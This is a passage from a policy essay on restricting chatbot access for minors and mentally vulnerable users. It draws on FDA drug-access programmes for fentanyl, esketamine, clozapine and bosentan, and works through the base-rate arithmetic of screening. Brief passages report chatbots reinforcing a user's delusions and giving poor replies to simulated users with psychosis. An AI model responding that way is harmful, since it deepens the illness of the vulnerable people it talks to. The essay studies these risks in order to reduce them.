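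Another objection is that minors would lose something valuable. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a given week. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping them as users, and the figure doesn't show how much they learn. Many of the same teenagers may also use it for company. Still, the figure suggests that a complete ban would deprive many teenagers of something useful. This is a much weaker objection to a teen version, which would keep those uses.

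Critics also doubt that checks work. Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that lawmakers are copying ineffective social media rules. Ambrose would instead require phones and computers to offer a "child flag" that a parent switches on once, when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and other users would not have to prove their age.

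The flag would collect far less information than a universal check, but it would protect only children whose parents switch it on. The Youth AI Safety Institute says that parental controls on social media fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them, and an opt-in flag could easily fail for the same reasons.

Zhang Renwen, a researcher quoted by Koh, proposes applying the youth safety filters to everyone by default. A company could then let adults remove some of them by proving their age. A child who did nothing would stay protected, and only adults who wanted the less filtered version would have to show their face or a document. Adults unwilling to do either would lose little if the filters blocked little that adults need, but they would lose a lot if the filters blocked frank answers about sex, violence or self-harm.

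### Why vulnerability has no pregnancy test

A vulnerability check would address the harm more directly than an age check, since adults in a mental health crisis are also at risk. But companies have no cheap and accurate test for vulnerability. They can ask about suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or use software to scan what someone writes for warning signs, but both methods depend on what the person chooses to reveal.

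People also have good reasons to hide the truth. Mental illness carries stigma, and some people fear that disclosing it will lead to an involuntary stay in hospital, as some fear when calling a helpline. If an honest answer meant losing ChatGPT, the people who relied on it most would have the strongest reason to lie. They could also open a new account and answer differently.

The result of a vulnerability check goes out of date faster than that of a pregnancy test. Someone who is calm when they sign up for a chatbot may be suicidal a month later, after a bereavement or several nights without sleep, and may have recovered by the following week. The company would have to repeat the check often and could get it wrong each time.

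Even a correct answer wouldn't settle what to do, because some people with depression or in a crisis find chatbots helpful.

### The base-rate problem

The remaining difficulty is that a check's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of users who are at risk, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. That share matches OpenAI's weekly figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

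| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. With the same 1% error rate, 91% of the age check's flags were right, because minors are far more common among users than people planning suicide are. For half the flags to be right, the check could flag no more than about 0.14% of the people who are not at risk.

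Refusing access can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. The check flags only about 1.1% of users, with 7.4 false flags for each correct one. Refusal is therefore worthwhile if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times the average harm to a person who isn't. If refusal reliably saved lives, it would easily meet that threshold, because a life matters far more than a subscription.

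But refusal probably saves few lives. Saltz and Leibowicz quote a suicide rate of three or four in a hundred for people at high risk. At that rate, about 40 to 54 of the 1,350 would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The chatbot would probably not cause most of those deaths, and the people refused could move to another chatbot. If refusal prevented one death in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, the company would turn away 11,335 people to save about five. Refusal might also lead to some deaths among people who no longer talked to anyone but the chatbot.

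Repeating the check makes refusal even harder to defend. If a healthy user had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each week, and the errors were independent, they would have about a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. But the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists, nurses and the recently bereaved. Fewer users would then be wrongly flagged, but those users would be flagged more often.

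More false flags are acceptable when the response is milder. If a flag leads only to a kind sentence and a helpline number, a false flag takes a few seconds of the user's time, and seven false flags for each correct one is reasonable. Having a person review each flag would cost more. With ChatGPT's billion weekly users, this check would produce about 11 million flags a week to review.

A second check could reduce that number. Suppose it catches 90% of the at-risk people who reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would leave 1,215 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so 55% of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same conversation.

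### How accurate are real checks?

The example assumes better accuracy than existing questionnaires achieve. The PHQ-9 screens for depression with nine questions. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs pooled 58 studies of it in 2019 and found that, at the usual cut-off, it catches about 88% of people with major depression and wrongly flags about 15% of people without it. If 5% of a chatbot's users had major depression, the questionnaire would flag almost a fifth of all users, and only 24% of those flagged would have major depression. Unlike users being screened for access to a chatbot, the participants in those studies did not risk losing access by answering honestly.

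Software that predicts suicide also produces many false alarms, because suicide is rare. In 2019 Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 statistical models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Many were good at ranking people by risk, but in most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. Recognising someone who is writing about suicide now is easier than predicting a death months away, so software that reads conversations should do better, though it would still have to distinguish a person planning suicide from one writing a song about it.

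### Certifying the system for psychiatric use

In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) propose certifying the chatbot for use with psychiatric patients, rather than checking the user. They note that a language model tends to produce the reply that would suit most people who wrote the same message. If someone writes that a drug cartel is after them and asks what to do, sensible advice is usually to call the police or hide. That advice can strengthen a delusion in a person with paranoid schizophrenia.

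Garcia and colleagues argue that better fact-checking wouldn't solve this, because the chatbot can't tell from the message alone whether there is a cartel. Even if the chatbot knew the belief was false, the right response would depend on the patient. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the belief's importance to the patient, challenge it or steer the conversation elsewhere. Playing along is the only response that is generally wrong. They conclude that careful instructions and extra training can reduce the problem but not remove it.

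One proposed remedy, "Dynamic Contextual Certification", would introduce chatbots into psychiatric care in stages, for particular settings, and would allow the introduction to be reversed. It resembles the American rule that limits some drugs to certain settings, such as hospitals. It also largely avoids the base-rate problem, because most users in a psychiatric clinic are patients, so nobody has to find a few vulnerable people among a million others.

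Garcia and colleagues' argument relies on hypothetical conversations. It fits the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which simulated users with psychosis or mania received poor replies. But some chatbots in the audit did much better than others, which suggests that training may achieve more than Garcia and colleagues expect. Certification also covers only the settings that adopt it. Many of the first-episode patients in the Tennessee records had probably been using an ordinary chatbot at home before anyone had a reason to offer them a certified one.

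### Which checks are worth using

Age checks are worth using, and their strictness should depend on what minors would lose by being kept out. For companion chatbots and erotic features, minors would lose little and the risks look worse, so a company can reasonably demand proof of age. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is better to predict users' ages and give likely minors a teen version, as long as adults can easily correct mistakes. OpenAI should publish how often its system mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, and should move an account to the teen version as soon as the user says they are 13.

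Vulnerability checks should be used to offer people help during a conversation, not to decide who can use a chatbot. If current tools decided access, they would turn away many people who are in no danger, and people who are in danger would learn to hide it. The tools are good enough to prompt an offer of help, because a mistaken offer does little harm and someone in danger who has told nobody else may accept.

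## Certifying prescribers and supervisors

A company can't reliably tell which of its users are vulnerable, so it might ask a trained person to decide who gets access and to monitor those users afterwards. American drug programmes usually do this by certifying prescribers and pharmacies.

Certification protects patients only if certificate holders follow the rules. Many apparently broke them in the fast-acting fentanyl programme, which has an unusually full public record.

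### What a certificate requires

Under FDA's template for restricted programmes, a prescriber usually has to read the drug's label and the programme's teaching materials, take any training offered, pass a knowledge test and send in an enrolment form. A pharmacy typically names one person to do the same and to train the other staff. The drug's manufacturers run the programme and can usually warn, suspend or remove people who break its rules.

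Training and testing help when doctors don't know the rules, but only the threat of removal does much to deter doctors who know the rules and keep prescribing as before.

### How the fentanyl programme worked

Fentanyl is a very strong opioid. Its fast-acting versions were lozenges, tablets, films and sprays absorbed through the mouth or nose. FDA approved them only for cancer patients who had sudden flares of pain despite taking other opioids around the clock. Such patients are "opioid tolerant", which the label defines as having taken a set daily dose of an opioid, such as 60 mg of oral morphine, for at least a week. Fast-acting fentanyl can stop breathing at any dose in people without that tolerance.

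FDA's briefing document (2018) for a meeting of its advisers describes the early attempts at control. The first version for home use, a raspberry-flavoured lozenge on a stick called Actiq, came out in 1998 with warnings, education and child-resistant packaging. By 2008 FDA had reports of deaths among people who had taken a later version, Fentora, for migraine or back pain. Its advisers voted 17 to 3 against approving Fentora for pain without cancer, and asked for a programme that registered doctors and patients. The joint programme for all the products started in March 2012. For patients outside hospital, it worked like this:

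1. Prescribers and pharmacies trained, passed the test and enrolled. Distributors could supply only certified pharmacies.
2. The patient and prescriber signed an agreement about the risks. The prescriber had ten working days to send it in, during which the patient could fill up to three prescriptions.
3. For each prescription, the pharmacy's computer asked the programme for authorisation, through the network that pharmacies already used for insurance claims. The programme refused if the prescriber wasn't enrolled or the agreement was missing.

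The network could confirm that a doctor had enrolled and that a form had arrived, but the programme depended on the doctor to confirm that the patient was taking other opioids.

The programme soon required less of the doctor, too. The original agreement included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." Some doctors and manufacturers complained that this restricted clinical judgement, and in November 2013 FDA approved new wording that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are" and then listed the qualifying doses. A doctor could honestly sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid. FDA later called the rewording the programme's most significant change and said its effect on prescribing was unclear.

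### Knowing the rule and following it

In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (JAMA, 2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues reconstructed the programme's first five years from 4,877 pages of FDA documents, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents included six assessments by the manufacturers and the FDA's responses to them.

The manufacturers had surveyed prescribers, pharmacists and patients every year. They and FDA had agreed that 65% correct answers would count as adequate understanding.

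| Group | Knew the drugs were only for tolerant patients, 12 months | Same, 60 months | Answered correctly about long-term pain without cancer, 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 87.4% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| Pharmacists | 86.1% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| Patients | 90.6% | 89.4% | 39.0% |

Every group passed easily on the tolerance rule. But the respondents may have been better informed than their colleagues. The manufacturers contacted about 26,000 prescribers over five surveys, paid each participant $125, and stopped each survey at roughly 300 replies.

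Prescription records, however, suggested that many patients were not opioid-tolerant. FDA asked the manufacturers to check, and in their 48-month report they found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not filled a large enough opioid prescription beforehand. FDA's briefing puts the figure from the same report at up to 42%. A further analysis, submitted with the 60-month report, found a share between 34.6% and 55.4% depending on the product, so the problem was not confined to one brand. Such records can miss some opioids, such as those given in hospital, and FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method, but the method would have to be badly wrong for the true share to be small.

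The programme's rules listed prescribing to a non-tolerant patient as a violation, but the manufacturers reported no such violations, and Rollman and colleagues found no report of a prescriber being removed for one. The manufacturers were looking in call-centre reports and the programme's database, where a doctor's mistake would appear only if somebody chose to report it. They also made money on every prescription, which gave them little reason to look harder. FDA typically took eight to ten months to comment on each report, and it did not conclude until December 2017 that the programme was failing to meet most of its objectives.

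Some doctors seem to have disagreed with the limits. At 48 months, 106 of 310 prescribers said they gave the drugs to tolerant patients with long-term pain unrelated to cancer, which was legal but outside the approved use. Asked why, 38 said the drugs worked, 36 said they worked fast and 30 said other medicines had failed. More training would probably not have changed their minds.

### A brief fall in prescribing and a lasting change in who got the drugs

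The manufacturers' figures start after the programme did, so they can't show whether it helped. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, compared trends before and after March 2012, using 99,601 prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. One of the researchers worked at FDA.

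Prescribing fell by 26.7% when the programme began. About a year later it started to rise, and it returned to nearly its old level even though far fewer doctors were prescribing. The rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. According to press reports that Fleischman and colleagues cite, its manufacturer sold it aggressively and guided doctors and patients through the programme's requirements. Certification does little to limit prescribing if the seller helps doctors and patients meet the requirements.

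The share of first prescriptions going to people without known tolerance improved more durably. It was about 30% before the programme, fell by 22.5% at the start, to about 23%, and kept falling by roughly 2% a month. Opioid prescribing in general did not drop when the programme began, so a wider change in doctors' habits is a less likely explanation for the sudden fall.

These results are compatible with the much higher figures in the manufacturers' reports. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days, whereas the manufacturers required a full week of sufficient doses immediately before the prescription. The programme probably improved the choice of patients, while still letting through many who should not have had the drugs.

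It also kept the drugs from some of the people they were meant for. The initial drop was almost identical for patients with cancer (26.9%) and without it (27.0%), though the drugs were approved only for those with cancer. The initial drop therefore removed benefit and harm at about the same rate, and only the shift away from non-tolerant patients made *r* smaller than *k*. The result was somewhat better under a looser definition of cancer, but only temporarily.

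Neither study measured overdoses. In FDA's surveillance data, abuse per prescription appeared to rise under the programme while falling or holding steady for other opioids, but the numbers were small.

### Stricter rules for a disappearing drug

FDA announced stricter rules in March 2019. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, spoke of a possible "disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescribing behavior", as Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*. FDA approved the details in December 2020, and they took effect in March 2021, nine years after the programme began. FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the new rules lists the main ones:

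- Doctors had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription.
- Outpatient pharmacists had to verify it before dispensing, for example in state prescription databases.
- Everyone had to retrain, pass the test and enrol again.
- Each outpatient had to join a registry that tracked overdose, addiction and other harm.

The second rule brought the programme much closer to iPLEDGE by requiring, for the first time, that someone other than the prescriber confirm the key fact.

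There was little chance to learn whether this worked. The manufacturers stopped making all the fast-acting fentanyl products on 30 September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them, according to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. FDA said that it had not asked them to stop. *Risky Fentanyl 'Candy' Drugs Finally Discontinued in the United States* (2025), in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, attributes the decision to falling sales. The programme accepts no new patients, but formally stays in place while the drugs remain approved.

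Sales had been falling long before the new rules, from about 167,000 prescriptions in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017. Nobody had planned to measure access, so FDA could not tell whether the fall reflected more careful doctors, insurers' decisions or patients who needed the drugs and couldn't get them. Raeford Brown, an anaesthetist on the 2018 panel, thought the whole effort was misdirected and told the trade publication Pink Sheet, in *TIRF REMS Debate*, that the problem was having the products on sale at all.

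### Esketamine and the certified clinic

Esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other drugs, avoids much of this trouble because patients can take it only in a certified clinic. The spray can cause sedation, dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or the surroundings) and, rarely, slowed breathing. *Real-world outcomes of intranasal esketamine and intravenous ketamine induction therapy*, a 2026 study, describes a typical session. Patients use the spray themselves while a clinician watches. Staff measure blood pressure beforehand, after about 40 minutes and after two hours. Patients stay for at least two hours, leave only when a clinician judges them stable, and can't drive until after a night's sleep. The clinic files a report on the session within a week.

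Johnson & Johnson, the manufacturer, states that clinics must never give patients the esketamine spray to use at home. Taking the drug at the clinic largely guarantees that the condition for its use is met, as at natalizumab's infusion centres, whereas fentanyl's restrictions relied on a doctor's promise about a condition the doctor could not observe. A clinic could still cut the two hours short, but FDA requires audits, which the accounting firm KPMG carries out (Johnson & Johnson's *SPRAVATO* audit page).

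The arrangement also produces good data. *Real-World Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray* (Chepke, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) drew on 868,446 American sessions and estimated one case of slowed or impaired breathing per 20,000 sessions. Esketamine's main trials had reported none. The team also examined 50 cases worldwide, of which 43 began within the two-hour observation period. None of the 50 was fatal. One patient stopped breathing and received rescue breaths, and another had no pulse until staff performed CPR. Both might well have died at home alone, although both had other conditions or medicines that may have contributed. Three of the six researchers worked for the manufacturer, and there is no comparison group of home users.

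The programme was still in force in June 2026, when FDA approved a small change to its website (FDA's *NDA 211243/S-29 Supplement Approval*). The drawbacks are that sessions take up a lot of staff time and rural patients may have no clinic nearby (*Ketamine in psychiatry*, a review).

Supervision suits esketamine because most of the danger comes within two hours of a dose. The man who believed he had invented a groundbreaking formula came to that belief over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, and no clinic could have observed him for that long.

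### A chatbot on prescription

A doctor is the most familiar candidate for controlling access to a chatbot. On 6 November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for adults aged 22 or over with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. Craven (2025) reported the discussion in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*.

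Some members thought the chatbot could help people who were waiting for care or lived where there was none. But several wanted a clinician to stay involved, for instance by reviewing conversations, and wanted a way to bring in a human when necessary. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, wanted regular reports on how each patient was doing, "because I'm the one who wrote the prescription". For most of its existence, the fentanyl programme had no comparable routine way to find out what happened to patients after a doctor prescribed the drug.

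FDA then asked about selling the same chatbot over the counter. Goodman said this would make him "very nervous", and he would have limited it to mild depression. Ray Dorsey, another member, wanted years of safety data from thousands of people. When the questions turned to children, the committee's chair said members were so concerned that they didn't know what to say.

John Torous, a psychiatrist, raised a different problem by asking what such a chatbot should be compared with. Possible answers include medication, a walk, and a chat with a bot about something else. The choice also matters for prescribers, because when they turn someone down, they are in effect choosing the alternative.

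According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the committee advised starting with use under a clinician's supervision and moving towards more independent use as evidence allowed. Companies would screen patients for other conditions first, plan how to hand urgent cases to a person, and state on the label what qualifications a prescriber needs.

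No such product has reached the market through FDA's normal route. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, written for the maker of a mental health app, Moen (2026) checked FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in late September and found no generative AI for any mental health condition. The closest recent product is Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for adults with schizophrenia, but it is not a conversational AI. Patients use it alongside care from a clinician (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). In August 2026, FDA was still asking for comments on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

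A prescription rule would also not restrict general-purpose chatbots, whether or not FDA has authority over them. Someone who couldn't get the therapy chatbot could use ChatGPT instead. So the rule would restrict the product with the best evidence behind it and leave people with one that researchers have barely tested as a treatment.

### Clinicians as supervisors of ordinary chatbots

Clinicians could instead supervise their patients' use of ordinary chatbots. Many already have patients who consult one. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a primary care guide by Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), warns that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to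 judge its accuracy.

Supervision by a clinician seems worth trying for patients who are already in treatment. A psychiatrist and a patient who has had a psychotic episode could agree on what the patient uses a chatbot for, and on whether the psychiatrist sees summaries of the conversations. The patient would have to consent freely. The woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts had a therapist. If the therapist had been able to read those conversations, the woman might have got help sooner, or she might have told nobody at all.

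Making supervision by a clinician a condition of access for everyone would fail, because it would shut out the many people with a mental illness who get no treatment. Clinicians would also have too many conversations to review, even if they read only those that software flagged. Reviewing the 11 million weekly flags in the earlier example, at ten minutes each, would take about 46,000 clinicians working full time.

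It's also unclear what the clinician would certify. A pharmacist can look up whether a patient has filled a morphine prescription, but no record shows whether someone will be safe with a chatbot next month. The clinician would have to guess, and would probably guess cautiously if liable for mistakes.

### Schools, employers and the company itself

Schools have some advantages as gatekeepers. They know their pupils' ages, control the accounts they provide, and employ adults who may notice when a pupil stops sleeping or talking to friends. But schools mainly supervise homework done on school accounts. Riskier conversations are more likely to happen at night, on a pupil's own phone and account, where the school has no control and arguably shouldn't have any.

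Employers are a worse choice. Employees who fear for their jobs have good reason to hide distress from a system that reports to their employer, and an employer that finds out may misuse the information. An employer can reasonably limit the product to work, for example by providing a chatbot that declines to act as a companion. That restricts what people use the chatbot for without requiring the employer to judge anyone's mental health.

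The closest equivalent to esketamine's clinic is probably the chatbot company. Every conversation with a hosted chatbot takes place on servers that the company runs or rents, much as every dose of esketamine is taken in a certified clinic. A regulator could therefore certify the company instead of millions of supervisors, and have outsiders audit how it responds when a user seems to be in danger. The fentanyl programme is a warning against letting companies audit themselves, since they would be looking for faults in a service they profit from. A company also can't monitor a user as well as a clinic can, because it receives only what the user types, says or uploads, whereas a nurse can see that a patient has stopped breathing.

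### Approved users for cyber and biology models

AI companies already use one kind of restricted access. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This shows that tiered access to a chatbot is practical.

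But Anthropic's scheme protects third parties, and several things that make it workable would not carry over to protecting users from themselves.

The difference arises partly because the company can check public records to confirm that an applicant is a real hospital laboratory or security firm, and the answer will probably be the same next year. No record shows whether a user is becoming manic, and a user's condition can change within days. There are also relatively few organisations that need advanced help with software vulnerabilities or viruses, so staff can examine their applications one at a time.

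Wrongly refusing access also does less harm to an organization than to an individual user. A laboratory that Anthropic turns down can still use Fable for most of its work, while a lonely person who loses a chatbot may have nothing comparable. The threat of losing access gives a security firm good reason to control what its staff do with Mythos, because the firm has a reputation and a business to protect, but removing access from a user in crisis could itself harm them.

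Most importantly, professional standing is a poor guide to a person's own vulnerability. A well-credentialed virologist can become depressed or delusional like anyone else, and the approval process for Mythos would not detect it. A company that treated its list of approved professionals as a list of safe users would repeat the mistake of the fentanyl programme, which checked for a certificate when the danger lay in the patient's condition.

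The default in the Anthropic scheme may still be useful. Everyone gets the more restricted version, and only those who want more have to prove that they qualify. Zhang Renwen's proposal for youth filters works the same way. A company could restrict a few optional features this way, such as a persona that acts as a romantic partner, but the condition for unlocking them would have to relate to the user's own risk. Age is the only such condition that companies can currently check with much confidence.

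## Monitoring people while they use the product

Someone who passes a check on the first day can still be harmed months later, so some drug programmes keep testing patients for as long as they take the drug. The American programme for clozapine did this for 35 years. FDA ended it in June 2025, although the drug's main danger has not changed and the agency still recommends the tests.

### Why clozapine came with blood tests

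Roughly a third of people with schizophrenia get too little relief from antipsychotics other than clozapine. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024) describes the trial behind clozapine's approval, in which 30% of such patients responded to clozapine and 4% to an older drug. A second trial followed patients at high risk of suicide for two years. Of those on clozapine, 24% attempted suicide or went into hospital to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% of those on another antipsychotic.

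The danger became clear in Finland in 1975. Six months after clozapine went on sale there, 17 patients had developed agranulocytosis (an older name for severe neutropenia) and 8 of them had died, according to *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026). Several countries withdrew the drug, and the FDA did not approve it until 1989.

A blood test can help because the number of neutrophils, the white cells affected, often drops before an infection sets in and usually recovers once the patient stops the drug. From 1989, pharmacies could dispense clozapine only with a record of a recent test, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". Patients got only enough tablets to last until the next test. At first they needed a test every week for as long as treatment lasted. The FDA relaxed this in 1998 and again in 2005, when it adopted the present schedule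 of weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the rest of the first year, and monthly tests after that.

Patients with a low result had to pause the drug, and those with a very low one had to stop it for good. The manufacturer kept a national list of patients who must never take clozapine again. In 2015 FDA dropped the list, lowered the cut-offs and set separate ones for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless low count that is most common in people of African descent. Before then, the same cut-offs applied to everyone, so some people with this condition could lose the drug even though their count was normal for them.

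### A rule that FDA mostly did not enforce

By 2015 clozapine had six registries, one for each group of manufacturers, and FDA merged them into a single REMS. The REMS required pharmacists to have a blood test result from the previous seven days before dispensing the drug. But the new website had technical problems that kept patients from getting clozapine, and FDA suspended the main requirements within about two months. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing the seven-day rule would leave 52% of patients without the drug, and FDA never enforced it.

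The agency did enforce other parts for a while, such as certification for doctors and pharmacies. Then in November 2021 the manufacturers changed contractors, everyone had to enrol again, and callers waited a long time for help. FDA stopped enforcing the rest, a month before iPLEDGE's new website failed in much the same way. After FDA's decision, a pharmacy could legally dispense clozapine without a blood result, though some hospitals and pharmacies still required one. Leah Hart, a risk management analyst at FDA, told the agency's advisers that an estimated 65% to 75% of patients had still been taking part since February 2023.

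### When the danger is greatest

The FDA commissioned several studies before deciding what to do. The most complete data came from the health system for American veterans, which followed 6,488 new clozapine users between 1999 and 2023. A review of medical records confirmed 25 cases of severe neutropenia.

| Months on clozapine | Recommended testing | Cases | Cases per 1,000 patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|
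| 0–3 | Weekly | 12 | 8.9 |
| 3–6 | Weekly | 4 | 4.1 |
| 6–9 | Every two weeks | 2 | 2.4 |
| 9–12 | Every two weeks | 0 | 0 |
| 12–18 | Monthly | 1 | 0.8 |
| 18–24 | Monthly | 1 | 0.9 |
| 24–36 | Monthly | 0 | 0 |
| 36–60 | Monthly | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60–96 | Monthly | 4 | 1.6 |
| Over 96 | Monthly | 0 | 0 |

Almost two-thirds of the cases came in the first six months. The later figures are based on very few cases, so the apparent rise after five years may be chance. Larger studies also show the early peak. According to FDA's label, the risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks, and *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reports that agranulocytosis was about 70 times rarer by the third year than in the first.

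The tests probably save lives. In early reports, before routine testing, 35% to 44% of patients with severe neutropenia died, compared with 6% or fewer in later studies of patients who had regular tests. Some of that improvement must come from better treatment of infections, including drugs that stimulate the bone marrow to make white cells.

### How many patients had the tests

Insurance records showed much less testing than the label recommends. In about a fifth of treatment episodes, the patient had no recorded blood count during the first six months, when the risk is highest. Only about 12% of new users were tested at least every ten days throughout that period. Veterans were tested more often, and about 70% had at least 21 tests in six months.

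The manufacturers' own reports, by contrast, suggested high adherence, but they covered only patients taking part in the programme. The manufacturers of fast-acting fentanyl had also been reassured by records that could not show what was going wrong.

The insurance records also provide weak evidence that some doctors test less when nobody checks. The share of episodes with no test in the first six months was 15.8% between 2010 and September 2015, 20.1% over the next four years and 21.9% in 2020 and 2021. The first rise coincides with the new programme and its suspended rules. But the mix of patients may also have changed, and in the last period the pandemic kept people away from clinics.

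### The advisers' vote and the end of the programme

FDA's advisers met on 19 November 2024 and voted 14 to 1 that safe use of clozapine did not require doctors to document blood results and pharmacies to verify them, and 14 to 1 that it did not require the programme's training. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most members trusted doctors to keep testing, as they do for other dangerous drugs without such a programme. Some expected that a few patients would miss tests and accepted this in exchange for easier access. Several also thought the programme made doctors concentrate on neutropenia and overlook clozapine's other dangers, such as severe constipation and inflammation of the heart. One member, Sascha Dublin, called the programme's approach "punitive and technocratic" (Psychiatric News, 2024).

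The strongest complaint was that paperwork interrupted treatment. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports that patients and doctors told the committee about delays that led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* describes some of the interruptions as life-threatening. In a survey for FDA, 60% of responding doctors agreed that the requirements had often delayed patients' treatment. Many people who could benefit from clozapine were clearly going without it. In 2023 about 148,000 Americans filled an outpatient prescription for the drug, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that other drugs had not controlled. None of this evidence shows how many people relapsed or died because of the programme.

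de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori (2026), in *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed*, put the tradeoff in numbers for Japan. They argue that 10,000 more prescriptions might prevent up to 400 suicides and cost one death from agranulocytosis. That is an upper estimate from people campaigning for looser rules, but even a tenth of the benefit would favour wider use.

In February 2025 FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, which formally ended on 13 June. FDA (2025) reasoned that doctors now understand the risk better than they did in 1989, that the label and a new patient leaflet are enough, and that ending the programme should improve access. The recommended test schedule stayed the same.

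Europe has instead reduced testing. The Italian medicines agency, AIFA (2025), told doctors that the European recommendations had changed because the risk falls after the first 18 weeks and keeps falling after two years. Patients there can move to yearly tests after two years without neutropenia, whereas the American label still recommends monthly tests for life. In *Clozapine Monitoring in the Post-REMS World*, Meyer and Rubio (2025) advise American doctors that stopping clozapine may be the greater danger when a long-term patient would rather give it up than keep having blood drawn. They suggest that the doctor and patient agree on fewer tests and record why.

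### The case for keeping some of it

Diana Zuckerman, who runs a nonprofit research centre, agreed that the programme was too burdensome but wanted FDA to keep careful monitoring in the early months (*Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Joint Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2024). She argued that many doctors don't read labels or don't remember them. Some institutions had followed the programme's rules even when FDA wasn't enforcing them, which suggests that an official requirement influences doctors even without penalties, so they might test less once it was gone.

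*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* reports that two-thirds of prescribers who responded to a national survey thought the programme's good features outweighed the bad. But the survey covered only doctors who prescribed clozapine, so it left out any who never prescribed it because of the paperwork.

The adviser who voted to keep the documentation rule suggested a simpler requirement as a compromise. It would apply for the first 18 weeks, and pharmacies could waive it if a patient would otherwise go without the drug. This seems to fit the evidence better than either lifelong enforcement or none. But FDA had a practical objection to partial versions. A pharmacy can refuse an uncertified doctor's prescription only if the pharmacy is also in the system, so keeping one requirement tends to mean keeping several.

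Early data on access are ambiguous. Preusch and colleagues studied the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder, from January 2024 to May 2026. After March 2025, the average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 a month per 10,000 patients not already on the drug. But the average number of new prescriptions fell from 154 to 140 a month, because the number of patients in the data shrank sharply. If the patients who dropped out of the data were less likely to need clozapine, the rate would have risen without any change in how doctors prescribed. The study did not cover blood tests or neutropenia, so it can't show whether patients are now less safe.

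### Bosentan and the unverified liver test

Bosentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, but it can damage the liver. Its access programme required a liver test before treatment and monthly tests after that. The doctor had to confirm that the first test had been done, and the patient had to confirm the later ones.

*Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* (Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) used insurance claims to check whether 742 people who started bosentan between 2001 and 2013 had the required monthly tests. Only 70.5% had one before their first supply. Among patients who collected the drug at least 12 times, between 53% and 64% had a recent test at any given refill. For 29.3% of all patients, fewer than half of their supplies followed a test. A 2006 letter reminding doctors of the requirement made no visible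 difference.

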